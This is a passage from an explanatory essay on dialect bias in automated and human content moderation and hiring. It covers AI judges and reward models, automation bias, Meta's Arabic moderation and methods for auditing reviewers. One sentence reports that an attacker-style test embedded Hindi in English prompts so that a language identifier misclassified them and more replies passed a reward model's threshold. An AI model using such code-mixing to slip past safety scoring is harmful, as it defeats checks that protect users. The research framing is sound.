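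Suppose a platform removes every post that its classifier scores above 0.9, sends posts between 0.5 and 0.9 to moderators, and leaves the rest up. The score roughly matches the share of labellers who flagged similar posts. If 60% of outside labellers flagged a harmless AAE phrase, posts containing it score about 0.6 and go to a moderator. If 95% did, the posts score about 0.95 and are removed without review. The more widely the labellers shared a mistake, the less likely a moderator is to catch it. Perspective gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95%, so this platform would have removed the sentence automatically.

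Sami, Sumit and colleagues (2026) used a design of this kind in *Benchmarking Bengali Dialectal Bias*, which tested how well 19 openly available language models understood questions in nine regional dialects. They chose the topics and question types, had a language model write 400 questions in standard Bengali, and produced a version of each in every dialect, which native speakers corrected. The models answered the standard and dialect versions in standard Bengali. A language-model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then compared each model's two answers and scored the dialect answer from 0 to 10, giving the most weight to whether the model had understood the question.

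Average scores ranged from 7.68 for the Tangail dialect, which is close to standard Bengali, to 5.44 for Chittagong, which is far from it. Bigger models did not reliably score higher. OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter open model scored 8.32 on Chittagong questions, while the 120-billion-parameter version scored 5.12.

The judge produced 68,395 of these verdicts, each with a confidence rating from 1 to 5. People first checked 100 verdicts at each confidence level and disagreed with some of those rated 3 or below. They then re-examined every verdict rated 3 or below and left the rest unchanged.

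Checking some confident verdicts first was a good precaution, but 100 is a small sample for nine dialects. If it was spread evenly, it contained about eleven verdicts per dialect at each level. Finding no errors in eleven verdicts is compatible with an error rate of up to 24% in that dialect. A judge that regularly misread one dialect with high confidence could therefore have passed the check.

That probably didn't happen often here, because the judge had the standard version of each question and an English translation, which a moderation system doesn't have. Sami and colleagues also ran a test that required the judge to know more about the dialect. They had language models rate 125 machine translations into five dialects and compared the ratings with those of native speakers. On a scale where 1 means identical ratings, the best model reached 0.73 for the Mymensingh dialect but only 0.19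 for Noakhali, although each figure is based on just 25 translations.

One Noakhali translation shows how such an error could escape review. It spelled the word for "one" differently from the reference translation, but both spellings stand for the same sound. A native speaker gave it 10 out of 10. Two language models gave it 7 and 6, despite instructions to ignore spelling differences that don't affect the sound. Some projects ask people to step in when two models disagree, but these scores were only one point apart.

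The judge's confidence rating depends on the judge detecting a difficulty. The judge was instructed to choose the lowest level if the dialect was largely unintelligible. But a model, like an outside reviewer, can misread "He stay acting stupid" as "He is still acting stupid" without detecting any difficulty.

### Language models as reviewers

A language-model judge is cheap enough to run on every verdict, so no case has to wait for a human reviewer. But the check is worth little if the judge has the same bias as the system or as the people it replaces. There is good reason to expect this, because all 19 models in Törnberg's study rated AAE as less professional.

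Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara (2026), in *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese*, compared how people and language models judged emails by learners of Japanese and native speakers' rewrites of them. Each of 1,536 native speakers read one email and rated its writer from 1 to 5 on three statements each for status ("intelligent"), solidarity ("approachable") and fluency ("clear"). Six language models rated 145 pairs of emails on the same statements. Neither group was told anything about the writers.

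The native speakers rated learners lower than native writers by 1.11 points on fluency, 0.57 on status and 0.49 on solidarity. All six models also rated the learners lower on all three. GPT-5.4's gap was 0.95 on fluency and 0.62 on status, the latter slightly larger than the native speakers' gap. Every model had a smaller solidarity gap than the native speakers did, and the largest was 0.38.

The models' ratings were bunched more tightly than people's, so a smaller gap in points can be just as large a penalty. When most candidates score between 3.5 and 4, losing 0.4 points can move someone from the top of a list to the bottom.

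Unlike people, the models also rated learners with some first languages lower than others. Orita and colleagues suggest that people reacted to the writers as outsiders, while the models reacted to details of the text. But each email had only four or five human ratings on average, and people's ratings vary a lot, so the study could easily have missed smaller differences between groups of learners.

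Companies often test a language-model judge by measuring how closely it agrees with people. In this study, a model could have improved its agreement by copying the native speakers' prejudice more exactly. The models' explanations would not have revealed the problem either. The models clearly rated learners as less competent, but their written justifications were mostly about grammar and fluency, and at most 11% mentioned competence.

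The results apply only partly to dialect. A learner's email may contain real mistakes, so a lower fluency rating can be accurate, but "She tired" is correct in African American English. The status ratings are more relevant, because neither a learner's grammar nor a dialect speaker's is good evidence of intelligence.

Machine judges can also be biased in favor of languages with less text on the web. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, gave four language-model judges and four reward models the same prompts and replies in 23 languages, using professional translations. The models tended to score replies higher in the languages with less web text, with Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic near the top and English, French and Italian near the bottom. The language-model judges' average scores differed by about half a point on a five-point scale between the highest- and lowest-scoring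 languages.

This leniency matters when a system accepts every reply above a fixed score. With the cut-off set at the median score across all languages, one reward model accepted 23% of English replies and 67% of Ukrainian ones in a safety test. A bad reply to a loaded question about free speech failed in English but passed in Ukrainian. The same model picked the better of two replies 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian, so a developer who looked only at those figures would have missed the gap in acceptance rates.

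Zhou and colleagues found that models tended to give higher scores to text they predicted less well. That tendency alone should raise scores for AAE too, because Yang's base models predicted it less well than standard English. But *Rejected Dialects* found that all 17 of its reward models scored standard replies above AAE versions of them. A plausible reason is that models treat an unfamiliar language as a language in its own right but treat a dialect as a faulty version of the standard variety. Nobody has tested this, and models could treat dialects that differ greatly from their standard variety in either way.

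A project leader therefore can't guess from a dialect's rarity whether a judge will be too harsh and silence harmless speakers, or too lenient and let through abuse written in their dialect. Comparing pairs of replies within the dialect will not reveal either fault, because a judge can rank the replies correctly while scoring all of them too high or too low.

One fix is to set a separate cut-off for each variety, but the system must first identify the variety. When Zhou and colleagues put Hindi content inside English prompts, a language identification tool labelled 44% of the prompts as English. The share of replies that passed rose from 50% to 75%. Their test imitated an attacker, but many dialect speakers routinely mix dialect with the standard variety.

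### Whether the reviewer overrides the machine

Reviewers who see a machine's verdict first may judge a case differently than they would have alone. One reason is anchoring, in which people start from a figure or answer they have seen and don't move far enough from it. A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is good.

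Automation bias can undo much of the benefit of hiring a good reviewer. Suppose a community reviewer working alone would wrongly flag 10% of harmless dialect posts. If she sees the machine's flag first and accepts it without real thought in 30% of cases, she will uphold 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 37% of the wrong flags, almost four times her error rate when working alone.

That calculation may still overestimate reviewers' accuracy, because it assumes that flagged posts are no harder to judge than others. A classifier trained on people's labels tends to flag the posts that people misjudge, so a reviewer with the same background as the labellers will see an unusually large number of posts that they also misjudge.

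The experiments on this question concern race, gender and nationality. None tests dialect.

#### Following biased hiring advice

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports the full results of the University of Washington experiment, which tested what happens when reviewers have little bias of their own. The 528 participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for a job. Two candidates were white and two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. These four were equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and was included to hide the study's purpose and catch inattentive participants. The table shows the results for well-paid jobs. A choice "favours" white candidates if it includes both of them and only one of the other two qualified candidates.

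| Simulated advice | Advice favouring white candidates | Choices favouring white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% |
| Neutral | 50.0% | 48.8% |
| Moderately for white candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% |
| Strongly for white candidates | 100% | 90.4% |
| Moderately for the others | 26.3% | 25.0% |
| Strongly for the others | 0% | 9.3% |

Participants treated the groups almost equally when they had no advice, but when the advice was moderately biased, they reproduced its bias almost exactly. They resisted only the most extreme advice, and only slightly. The result for moderate bias is more worrying because Wilson and colleagues based the moderate bias towards white candidates on tests of real models. Participants who called the advice poor or unimportant still followed it in some conditions.

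The four qualified candidates in the study were equally good, so participants had no strong reason to reject the machine's choice and may have used it to break a tie. A reviewer who can see that a machine has misread a sentence has a much better reason to object. For example, an AAE speaker who knows what "I been told you that" means might be far harder to sway than these participants were.

The result could be worse for stereotyped judgements. The participants chose fairly when left alone, but many listeners think less of a speaker who uses African American English (AAE). If the machine also rates that speaker lower, its rating will confirm what these listeners already believe.

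#### Professionals who often ignore the advice

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reached a seemingly opposite result. The study involved 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played a game about repaying money, and the professionals earned more if they chose people who had done well.

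One group of professionals decided alone. A second had advice from a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" program that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the two advised groups which kind of program they had and warned the third group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals often ignored the advice of both programs. Even when a program rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They were no more likely to follow the fair program than the generic one. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, so Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

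The biased advice still changed the outcome. Professionals who decided alone favoured women, those with the fair program showed no gender preference, and those with the generic program favoured men. Advice can evidently shift the overall result even when people reject it nearly half the time, because its small effects are all in the same direction. A company whose reviewers often override the machine therefore can't conclude that they are removing its bias.

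The researchers also conclude that professionals overrode the fair program to suit their own discriminatory preferences. Those preferences did influence choices, but about as much with the fair program as with the generic program or no program. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary of the work, recommends monitoring decision outcomes instead of relying on individual overseers.

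Agreement was 90% in one experiment and 55% in the other, probably largely because the tasks differed. The American participants chose between equally qualified people. The European professionals saw applicants who differed in age, education, income and interview score, and they had just stated which of these they cared about. Moderators are probably more like the Americans when a post is ambiguous and they have only seconds to decide, and more like the Europeans when they have firm views of their own.

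#### Recruiters who can search beyond the machine's list

The most encouraging evidence comes from ordinary work rather than an experiment. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 searches for job candidates over 27 months at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. For each vacancy, a program suggested 100 people from a database of CVs. Recruiters could check or skip these suggestions, and could then search the database themselves.

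Their measure of gender fairness is the share of available women whom recruiters contacted, divided by the same share for men. A ratio of 1 means equal rates, and 0.7 means recruiters contacted women at 70% of the rate for men.

| How candidates were chosen | Ratio |
|---|---|
| The program's top suggestions, with no human review | 0.699 |
| Recruiters' choices from the program's suggestions | 0.791 |
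| Recruiters' own searches, with the suggestions skipped | 0.813 |
| Recruiters' own searches after checking the suggestions | 0.876 |
| All choices by recruiters who checked the suggestions | 0.854 |

Reviewing the program's list made the result fairer, but not quite as fair as when recruiters searched without it. Anchoring could explain the difference, but so could the list's omissions, since recruiters can't choose a woman the program left out. The highest ratio came from recruiters who checked the list and then looked beyond it. Moderators rarely have an equivalent step, because nobody asks them to search for abuse the filter missed.

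These differences don't prove that checking the list made recruiters fairer. Recruiters chose when to check it, partly based on the industry and how hard the job was to fill, so the comparison may reflect different kinds of vacancy. The ratio also compares women and men across the whole database, so if many vacancies were in construction, even a fair recruiter would contact fewer women.

Jobindex hid candidates' names, photos and gender from recruiters, which may have helped. A dialect is harder to hide because it is part of the text or speech the reviewer has to judge. Rewriting the text in the standard variety would hide the dialect but could also change the meaning.

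### Moderating Arabic dialects

Both steps have failed in Arabic content moderation. Schools and governments across the Arab world use formal, standard Arabic, but people speak, and often post, in regional dialects. A Palestinian may struggle to follow a Moroccan's dialect, so a moderator who speaks Arabic can still be an outsider to the dialect they are reviewing.

During the violence in Israel and Palestine in May 2021, users accused Facebook's owner, now Meta, of wrongly removing Palestinian posts. Meta commissioned a review from BSR, which advises companies on sustainability and human rights. BSR interviewed staff and people affected, and analysed human and automated enforcement decisions in Arabic and Hebrew. Its summary of *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine* reported both wrongful removals and failures to remove posts that broke the rules. BSR found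 no intentional bias, but listed poor routing of Arabic posts by dialect among the causes of unintentional bias.

The Intercept (2022) quoted the report's finding that Arabic posts may not have reached reviewers who understood their dialect. The report also described a classifier that repeated human reviewers' errors, and it attributed those errors to a lack of linguistic and cultural competence. The two problems can reinforce each other. A classifier that learns from moderators' wrongful removals will flag similar posts, and the next moderator then sees those posts already flagged.

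The Arabic and Hebrew posts also entered review at different rates. The digital rights organisation SMEX quotes BSR's finding that Meta's systems proactively detected potentially violating content at significantly higher rates in Arabic than in Hebrew. This alone doesn't prove bias, because one language could have more violating content. But SMEX also reports that BSR attributed some of the wrongful removals to errors in the classifiers for Palestinian Arabic.

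According to the report, users collected "false" strikes when Meta wrongly removed their posts, and the strikes then reduced the visibility of their accounts. Strikes can turn a moderate difference in error rates between groups into a very large difference in penalties. In the invented example at the start of this section, 15.8% of harmless dialect posts and 4.4% of harmless standard ones stayed flagged after review, a ratio of 3.6. Suppose a platform penalises any account with three strikes, and errors fall at random. After 20 harmless posts, about 63% of dialect writers would have been penalised, compared with about 6% of standard writers, a ratio of about 11.

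Meta responded in September 2022. Its director of human rights wrote in *An Independent Due Diligence Exercise into Meta's Human Rights Impact* (Sissons, 2022) that the company would carry out ten of BSR's 21 recommendations and part of four more. Meta was still assessing six and had rejected one. More than three years later, it was still reporting on this work in its *Israel Palestine HRDD Implementation update 2025* (2025). But the number of recommendations carried out is weak evidence of accuracy. To show that Palestinian users are better off, Meta would need to compare error rates by dialect before and after the changes.

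Newer automated systems have not solved the underlying problem. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open moderation systems, including two current multilingual ones, on separating harmful messages from similar-looking harmless ones. The more capable systems did better in nine of eleven languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters. These were not Meta's systems, and the results are for Arabic as a whole. Still, a platform that used such a system to decide which Arabic posts its moderators see would choose them little better than at random.

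### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring and education. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under the law, overseers should also remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*).

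A German hiring tool that marked down applicants for writing in Bavarian could fall under these rules. Most content moderation would not, because it is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

The rules do not apply yet. The law firm Cooley reports that an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the starting date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives a starting date of 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

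Article 14 doesn't require overseers to understand the dialects of the people a system judges. An overseer who doesn't know that "She BIN married" means she is still married may not realize that a verdict is wrong, even with full authority to reverse it. The duty to understand a system's limits could cover this gap if developers measured and disclosed how their systems perform on each dialect.

Being aware of automation bias is also a weak safeguard. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment knew that the generic program took gender and nationality into account, but it still shifted their preference from women to men. In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 of them discussed how they would handle such advice at work. They saw themselves as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override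 a machine and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out right.

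## Testing reviewers for dialect bias and reducing it

The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study wanted feedback on whether their decisions had turned out right. Reviewers rarely get such feedback about dialect. A moderator who upholds a mistaken flag on an AAE post never sees the same post in standard English, which they might have allowed. An audit with matched pairs supplies that comparison.

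### Running the audit

An auditor can work through these steps:

1. Write matched pairs of messages like those the reviewers normally handle, some harmless and some abusive.
2. Ask several speakers of the dialect whether the two versions mean the same and whether the dialect version sounds natural. Repair or drop the pairs that fail.
3. Give each reviewer only one version of each pair, chosen at random, so that everyone gets about as many dialect items as standard ones.
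4. Mix the items into ordinary work, a few at a time. Reviewers should know that tests take place, but not which items are tests.
5. Compare flags and scores for the two versions, first across all reviewers and then separately for community and outside reviewers.
6. If reviewers normally see a machine's verdict, attach the same verdict to both versions and compare the override rates. If the verdicts differed, the audit would pick up the machine's bias as well.

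The abusive pairs are there because a team could close its gap on harmless posts by no longer flagging anything in AAE.

Speakers of the dialect are the best people to write the pairs. For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024), 13 AAE speakers rewrote standard English problems and then corrected each other's versions where they sounded unnatural. They edited the standard text in place, which keeps the two versions close but may also keep phrasing that an AAE speaker wouldn't have chosen.

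The alternative is to start from real AAE, as *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* did with tweets. Three AAE speakers checked 2,000 of them for naturalness as well as meaning. All three gave the same naturalness judgment for 87.0% of the original tweets. Real people wrote these tweets, although a program classified them as AAE and may have misclassified some. An auditor who keeps only the texts that every speaker finds natural will probably discard some genuine AAE.

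### Measuring the gap

For each pair i, let aᵢ be the share of reviewers who flagged the dialect version and sᵢ the share who flagged the standard version. With n pairs, the estimate of the bias is the mean difference:

gap = (1/n) × Σ(aᵢ − sᵢ)

The standard error of the gap is the standard deviation of the n paired differences divided by √n. With a reasonable number of pairs, a gap of more than about two standard errors is significant at the 5% level. The same formula works for scores, with average scores in place of shares.

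This is a paired t-test, which Törnberg used on language models. Those tests counted each pair of texts once, however many answers the models gave about it. Asking about one text hundreds of times gives a very precise result for that text but is weak evidence about other AAE texts.

The number of items needed depends mostly on how small a gap the auditor wants to detect. If reviewers flag a share p₁ of the dialect versions and p₂ of the standard ones, the approximate number of independent items per version is:

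n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting the gap if it exists, at 80%. Telling 30% from 20% requires an n of 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290, and telling 25% from 20% requires about 1,090. Matching lowers these numbers somewhat if reviewers tend to treat the two versions of a pair alike.

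Comparing groups of reviewers takes more judgements than testing one group. Suppose outside reviewers flag 30% of the AAE versions and 20% of the standard ones, while community reviewers flag 20% of both. Showing that the two groups' gaps differ would take about 540 items per version in each group, or roughly 2,160 judgements in all. Detecting the outside reviewers' gap alone would take 580.

Auditing one reviewer takes even longer. That reviewer would have to judge all 580 test items, and if one item in twenty is a test, they would have to review 11,600 items in total. About five in every hundred fair reviewers would also show a significant gap in one direction or the other by chance. I would use the audit to judge a team or a procedure, and would be very reluctant to discipline anyone because of it.

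### Why reviewers should see only one version

A reviewer who sees "She tired" next to "She's tired" will guess that the test is about dialect bias. They may then give both the same score because they know they should, but still mark AAE down when they see it alone.

Walzenbach (2019), in *Hiding Sensitive Topics by Design?*, tested this kind of concealment in a German survey about religion. Respondents read five descriptions of families and rated each family's childcare fee on an 11-point scale from unfairly low to unfairly high. Some respondents saw the family's religion vary across the descriptions, while others saw the same religion in all five. Those who saw only one religion thought that Muslim families should pay more than families with no religion, by 0.39 points on the scale. The difference was only 0.07 points among those who saw religion vary.

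The evidence for concealment is weak. The difference between the two designs was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.078), and the only earlier study of the question, on gender and pay, had a result in the opposite direction.

People may also judge more fairly when they can compare. Harvard Kennedy School's *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias* summarises an experiment by Iris Bohnet and colleagues in which participants hired people for a maths or a verbal task. When participants considered one candidate at a time, they favoured men for maths and women for the verbal task, sometimes over better performers, but when they saw a man and a woman together, they chose by performance and the gender gap disappeared. They had test scores to compare, whereas the two items in a matched pair differ only in dialect, so equal scores from a reviewer would be harder to interpret.

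An audit should copy the conditions of the job, and most moderators see posts one at a time. Language models need separate tests with posts shown one at a time and side by side, because side-by-side comparison makes their bias worse. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, the gap between AAE and standard tweets, measured relative to its spread, grew by about 52% on average for DeepSeek-V3.

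Each reviewer in the audit described above gets test items in both dialects, which makes the test easier to spot than in the better-disguised half of Walzenbach's survey. However, a generally strict reviewer is strict with both dialects, so the strictness largely cancels out when the two are compared. Seeing both dialects shouldn't reveal the test if the reviewer's ordinary work already contains both.

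### What can go wrong with the pairs

If the paired versions differ in anything besides dialect, the audit will count reviewers' reactions to the other difference as dialect bias. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) found this problem in the best-known set of pairs, the 2,019 AAE tweets that crowdworkers rewrote in standard English. Hofmann and colleagues took matched pairs from this set, and the side-by-side study used it too.

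The instructions described standard English as the language of formal contexts and told the workers to spell out acronyms, correct punctuation and remove emoticons. The workers, who were not linguists, also removed contractions and swear words, although the instructions said to keep all swearing except the n-word. In over 10% of cases, the AAE tweet contained more swearing than its rewrite.

Some pairs hardly test dialect. One original has no obvious AAE grammar, and uses "ppl" and "that's" where the rewrite uses "people" and "that is". Other rewrites change the message. In a tweet about how badly men cope with pain, the writer tells them to "die real slow", while the rewrite ends with "What do you think?" A moderator would be right to flag the original and pass the rewrite.

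Defects like these can account for the whole measured gap. Suppose one pair in ten has extra swearing in the AAE version, and reviewers flag those versions for the swearing but pass the rewrites. A team with no dialect bias would then show a ten-point gap, as large as the one in the 30% and 20% example.

The critique makes me less confident in the size of the gaps measured with these tweets, but no less confident in their direction. Törnberg wrote new pairs with the same content in both versions, and all 19 models still rated the AAE version lower on several questions.

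Harvey and colleagues suggest that ordinary tweets by people who don't use AAE might be a better comparison than the rewrites, since they are equally casual. That would remove the difference in formality, but the messages would no longer match in content, because the two groups would be writing about different things. It is better to vary formality separately from dialect. In their audit of Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, Harvey and colleagues put each question into several dialects, then made every version progressively more casual by removing capitals, removing punctuation and adding typing errors. An auditor of human reviewers could write four versions of each message, careful and casual in each dialect, and show each reviewer only one of them.

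Pairs that differ in a single feature can also show what causes the errors. Rufus gave a wrong response to 6 of 108 questions like "Is this jacket machine washable?" but to 25 of 36 that dropped the "is". If a team's errors also clustered on one feature, its leader would know what to put in the glossary.

Harvey and colleagues converted their questions using the Multi-VALUE rules, a method they recommend only when speakers of the dialect are unavailable. The rules left many Chicano English questions unchanged, and changed some Appalachian English ones so much that the researchers discarded the converted versions and tried again. Unchanged questions would make reviewers look less biased than they are, because any difference in how reviewers treat two identical texts is due to chance.

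### The objection that no neutral standard exists

Someone might object that such an audit needs a neutral judge of what is offensive or professional, and that nobody is neutral. Speakers of a dialect disagree with each other, outsiders have their own prejudices, and the auditor is either a speaker or an outsider.

Measuring the gap between matched versions does not require a neutral judge. If two messages mean the same thing and the task is to flag threats, both should get the same verdict, whatever the correct verdict is. The auditor only needs people to agree that the meaning is the same, which is much easier than getting them to agree on what is offensive.

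A gap between the flag rates for AAE and standard English versions of the same texts doesn't show which rate is right. If reviewers flag 30% of the AAE versions and 20% of the standard ones, they may be too harsh on AAE, too lenient on standard English, or wrong about both. A team that flags everything has no gap. The auditor therefore needs to sort the pairs into harmless and abusive ones in advance. Someone has to judge which are which, but the auditor can limit the test to clear cases.

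A more serious difficulty is that two versions of a text with the same meaning shouldn't always be treated the same. A greeting in AAE may express closeness that the standard version lacks, and a reviewer who rates it as warmer has noticed a real difference. I'd limit the audit to questions where dialect should make no difference, such as whether a post is a threat or whether its writer is competent.

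### Recruiting people who know the dialect

Once an audit has found a gap, a project leader can try to reduce it in several ways. Some address reviewers' misunderstanding of the dialect, some address their attitudes towards it, and others address errors in how the project combines their judgements.

| Measure | Error it mainly addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting by fluency instead of race | Comprehension | Strong that speakers understand more, none that they are less prejudiced |
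| Stating the dialect or warning about bias | Comprehension, attitude or both | Moderate, mostly about accents |
| Written criteria with training | Attitude, and comprehension if the training covers the dialect | Moderate for race, very weak for dialect |
| Asking about meaning before acceptability | Comprehension | Indirect |
| Recording disagreement | Aggregation | Good that it keeps information, none that verdicts become fairer |
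| Letting community reviewers change the rules | Any of the three, depending on the rule | A few cases and no experiment |

Recruiting by race is convenient because survey sites already record it. But Black court reporters did not clearly understand AAE better than white ones, and racial categories are themselves messy. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023), which recruited by ethnicity, notes that ethnic groups are hard to treat as separate when people commonly identify with more than one.

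Projects can easily ask reviewers about language instead. Fleisig and colleagues asked their raters when they had learned English, whether people spoke the variety where they grew up, and with whom they used it. People can still overestimate what they know, so some projects add a test. The team that recruited the 13 AAE speakers decided against one because AAE varies from person to person and a test could exclude anyone who doesn't speak the textbook version. They relied on the speakers' self-descriptions and on the cross-checking.

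A paraphrase test might avoid both problems. Applicants would explain a dozen AAE sentences in their own words, including some that outsiders confidently misread, such as "I been told you that". This would test whether they understand the dialect without requiring them to speak it in a particular way. In *Towards a Deep Multi-layered Dialectal Language Analysis* (2022), 20 volunteers who used both AAE and mainstream English did a similar task, writing mainstream equivalents of AAE tweets, but this was the job itself rather than an entrance test.

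Speakers of the same dialect also differ from one another, and a project can plan for this. *DialectLLM* (2026) deliberately recruited Nigerian English speakers from Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa backgrounds. Such recruitment does not screen out prejudice, so community reviewers should go through the audit as well.

### Warnings and written criteria

In Sap and colleagues' experiment, crowdworkers rated a tweet as less offensive when they were told its likely dialect, but the instructions also explained particular words, which could have contributed to the change. An experiment on British accents separates the two effects better, because its warning didn't teach listeners how to understand the speakers.

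Accent Bias in Britain's *Reducing bias through training* describes how 480 members of the public rated three candidates for a job at a law firm. One spoke with Received Pronunciation, the traditional prestige accent, and the others with Multicultural London English and Estuary English. Before listening, the listeners received one of five kinds of message or none. A short warning that interviewers tend to favour standard accents narrowed the gaps in ratings most consistently. Asking listeners to commit to objective criteria helped only some listeners or some candidates.

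The warning must have worked on attitudes, or on people's wish to look fair. Everyone heard all three accents, and those who had just read about accent bias could easily guess the purpose. This may not matter for the candidates, since a fairer score helps them whatever the reason for it. It matters more for a moderator, who would have to keep up the effort through thousands of posts, while the experiment covered only three candidates. The warning takes so little effort that I would use it anyway, but I would not put it in a language model's instructions without testing it, because naming the dialect can increase a model's bias.

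Written criteria are meant to leave less room for reviewers' attitudes from the start. The best evidence comes from Quinn (2020), *Experimental Evidence on Teachers' Racial Bias in Student Evaluation*, in which 1,549 American teachers graded a short piece of writing presented as the work of a seven- or eight-year-old. Each teacher saw one of two versions, which were identical except that the child's brother was called Dashawn in one and Connor in the other. About 30% of teachers who saw the Dashawn version said it was at grade level, compared with about 35% for the Connor version. When the same teachers used a rubric for how well the child recounted an event, each version received one of the top two marks from about 37% of the teachers who saw it. Quinn gives these figures in Education Next's *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading*.

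The rubric may have left a gap of a few points, because with roughly 775 teachers per version, each gap has a margin of error of almost five points. The teachers also always used the rubric second, and it had four levels while the first scale had seven. The names signalled race, and none of the child's writing was in AAE. If an essay were in AAE, a rubric that included a line for "correct grammar" would make the bias part of the scoring criteria.

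*Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (Hou, 2024) sets criteria for offensive language that take non-standard English into account. Reviewers first decide whether a post targets someone else. They then score its aggression, adding 1 point for each kind of aggressive expression and half a point for anything that intensifies it, such as a rhetorical question. A post counts as toxic only if it is both aggressive and aimed at others. An AAE tweet that uses the n-word and "bitch" to joke about a couple is therefore not labeled toxic, because it attacks nobody.

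Hou tested the criteria with just four people, on 400 tweets drawn at random from a collection of hate speech and offensive language. Hou chose this collection partly because it has many clearly toxic tweets, which make it fairly easy to label. A marketing student and a linguistics student answered a plain question about whether each tweet was toxic or offensive. Two linguistics graduate students used the criteria after five hours of training.

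| | Without criteria | With criteria and training |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 2 | 2 |
| Same label | 76.5% | 92.5% |
| Kappa | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Hours of labelling per person | 4 to 4.5 | 7 to 8 |

With two people in each group, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the criteria, the training or the people. None of the four is recorded as an AAE speaker, and the marketing student found many of the AAE tweets hard to understand. Hou measured agreement rather than a gap between dialects, so the trained pair could have agreed more because they made the same mistakes.

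The criteria count the n-word as aggressive in itself. One trained annotator explained that a phrase counted as aggressive as long as some people saw it that way. Read literally, the rules could class a friendly greeting as toxic if it includes that word. Training would then teach all annotators to judge phrases by outsiders' reactions.

### Meaning, disagreement and authority

A project can catch misreadings by asking reviewers to paraphrase a post before they judge whether it is acceptable. If a speaker of the dialect finds the paraphrase wrong, the project discards the verdict, however confident the reviewer was. This would be too slow for every post, but a project could do it for a sample, or for posts with features that outsiders often misread.

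None of the studies described here tests whether this order of questions reduces wrong flags, but there is good evidence that agreement differs between the two kinds of question. *Data Caricatures* (2025), which examines AAE in language models' training text, reports agreement (kappa) of 0.75 on whether a text was in the dialect, 0.19 on whether it was appropriate and −0.02 on whether it reinforced a stereotype, with each answer reduced to yes or no. When people are asked only whether a text is acceptable, their answers combine their understanding of it with opinions on which they hardly agree.

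When reviewers disagree, the project can record the split and the reasons for it. The *DialectLLM* reviewers added comments, such as that a feature was common in Dublin, which a majority vote would have discarded. Recording this won't make any verdict fairer by itself, but it can help someone notice that the same community reviewer is repeatedly outvoted 2–1 on the same kind of post.

For that to have any effect, community reviewers need the power to change the rule. Zaghouani's guidelines would give dialect communities that power and a role in reviewing harms. In a small example of what this can achieve, AAE speakers got Ziems and colleagues to stop asking whether sentences were "acceptable". An error in a rule affects every post the rule covers, so correcting it can do more than outvoting a colleague on one post. But reviewers who look down on their own dialect could write that bias into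 a rule, and an audit before and after each change would help to catch it.

The same audit could test any of these measures. A project would apply the measure to a random half of its reviewers and compare the two halves' gaps, which takes the larger numbers calculated above. Until somebody does this with dialect text, I'd trust recruiting for fluency and checking paraphrases most, because comprehension errors are the ones we know best how to detect.

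### The burden on community reviewers

Most of these measures depend on people who are in short supply. For *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023), four AAE-speaking students aged 20 to 28 wrote all the standard English versions, and two of them were graduate students in sociolinguistics. Painter and colleagues had two annotators for each variety of English, and only one of the six was a woman. Of the 13 speakers who rewrote the reasoning problems, 11 gave demographic details. Nine of those 11 were men, and all were between 23 and 35. Older speakers and those with no connection to a university are probably the least likely to take part.

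Finding enough dialect speakers, without going back to the same few each time, is much harder than paying them. The four students earned between $18 and $27 an hour, depending on their university and whether they were undergraduates. At those rates, Hou's training and labelling would cost about $200 to $350 per person for 400 tweets, which a company that runs a moderation system can easily afford.

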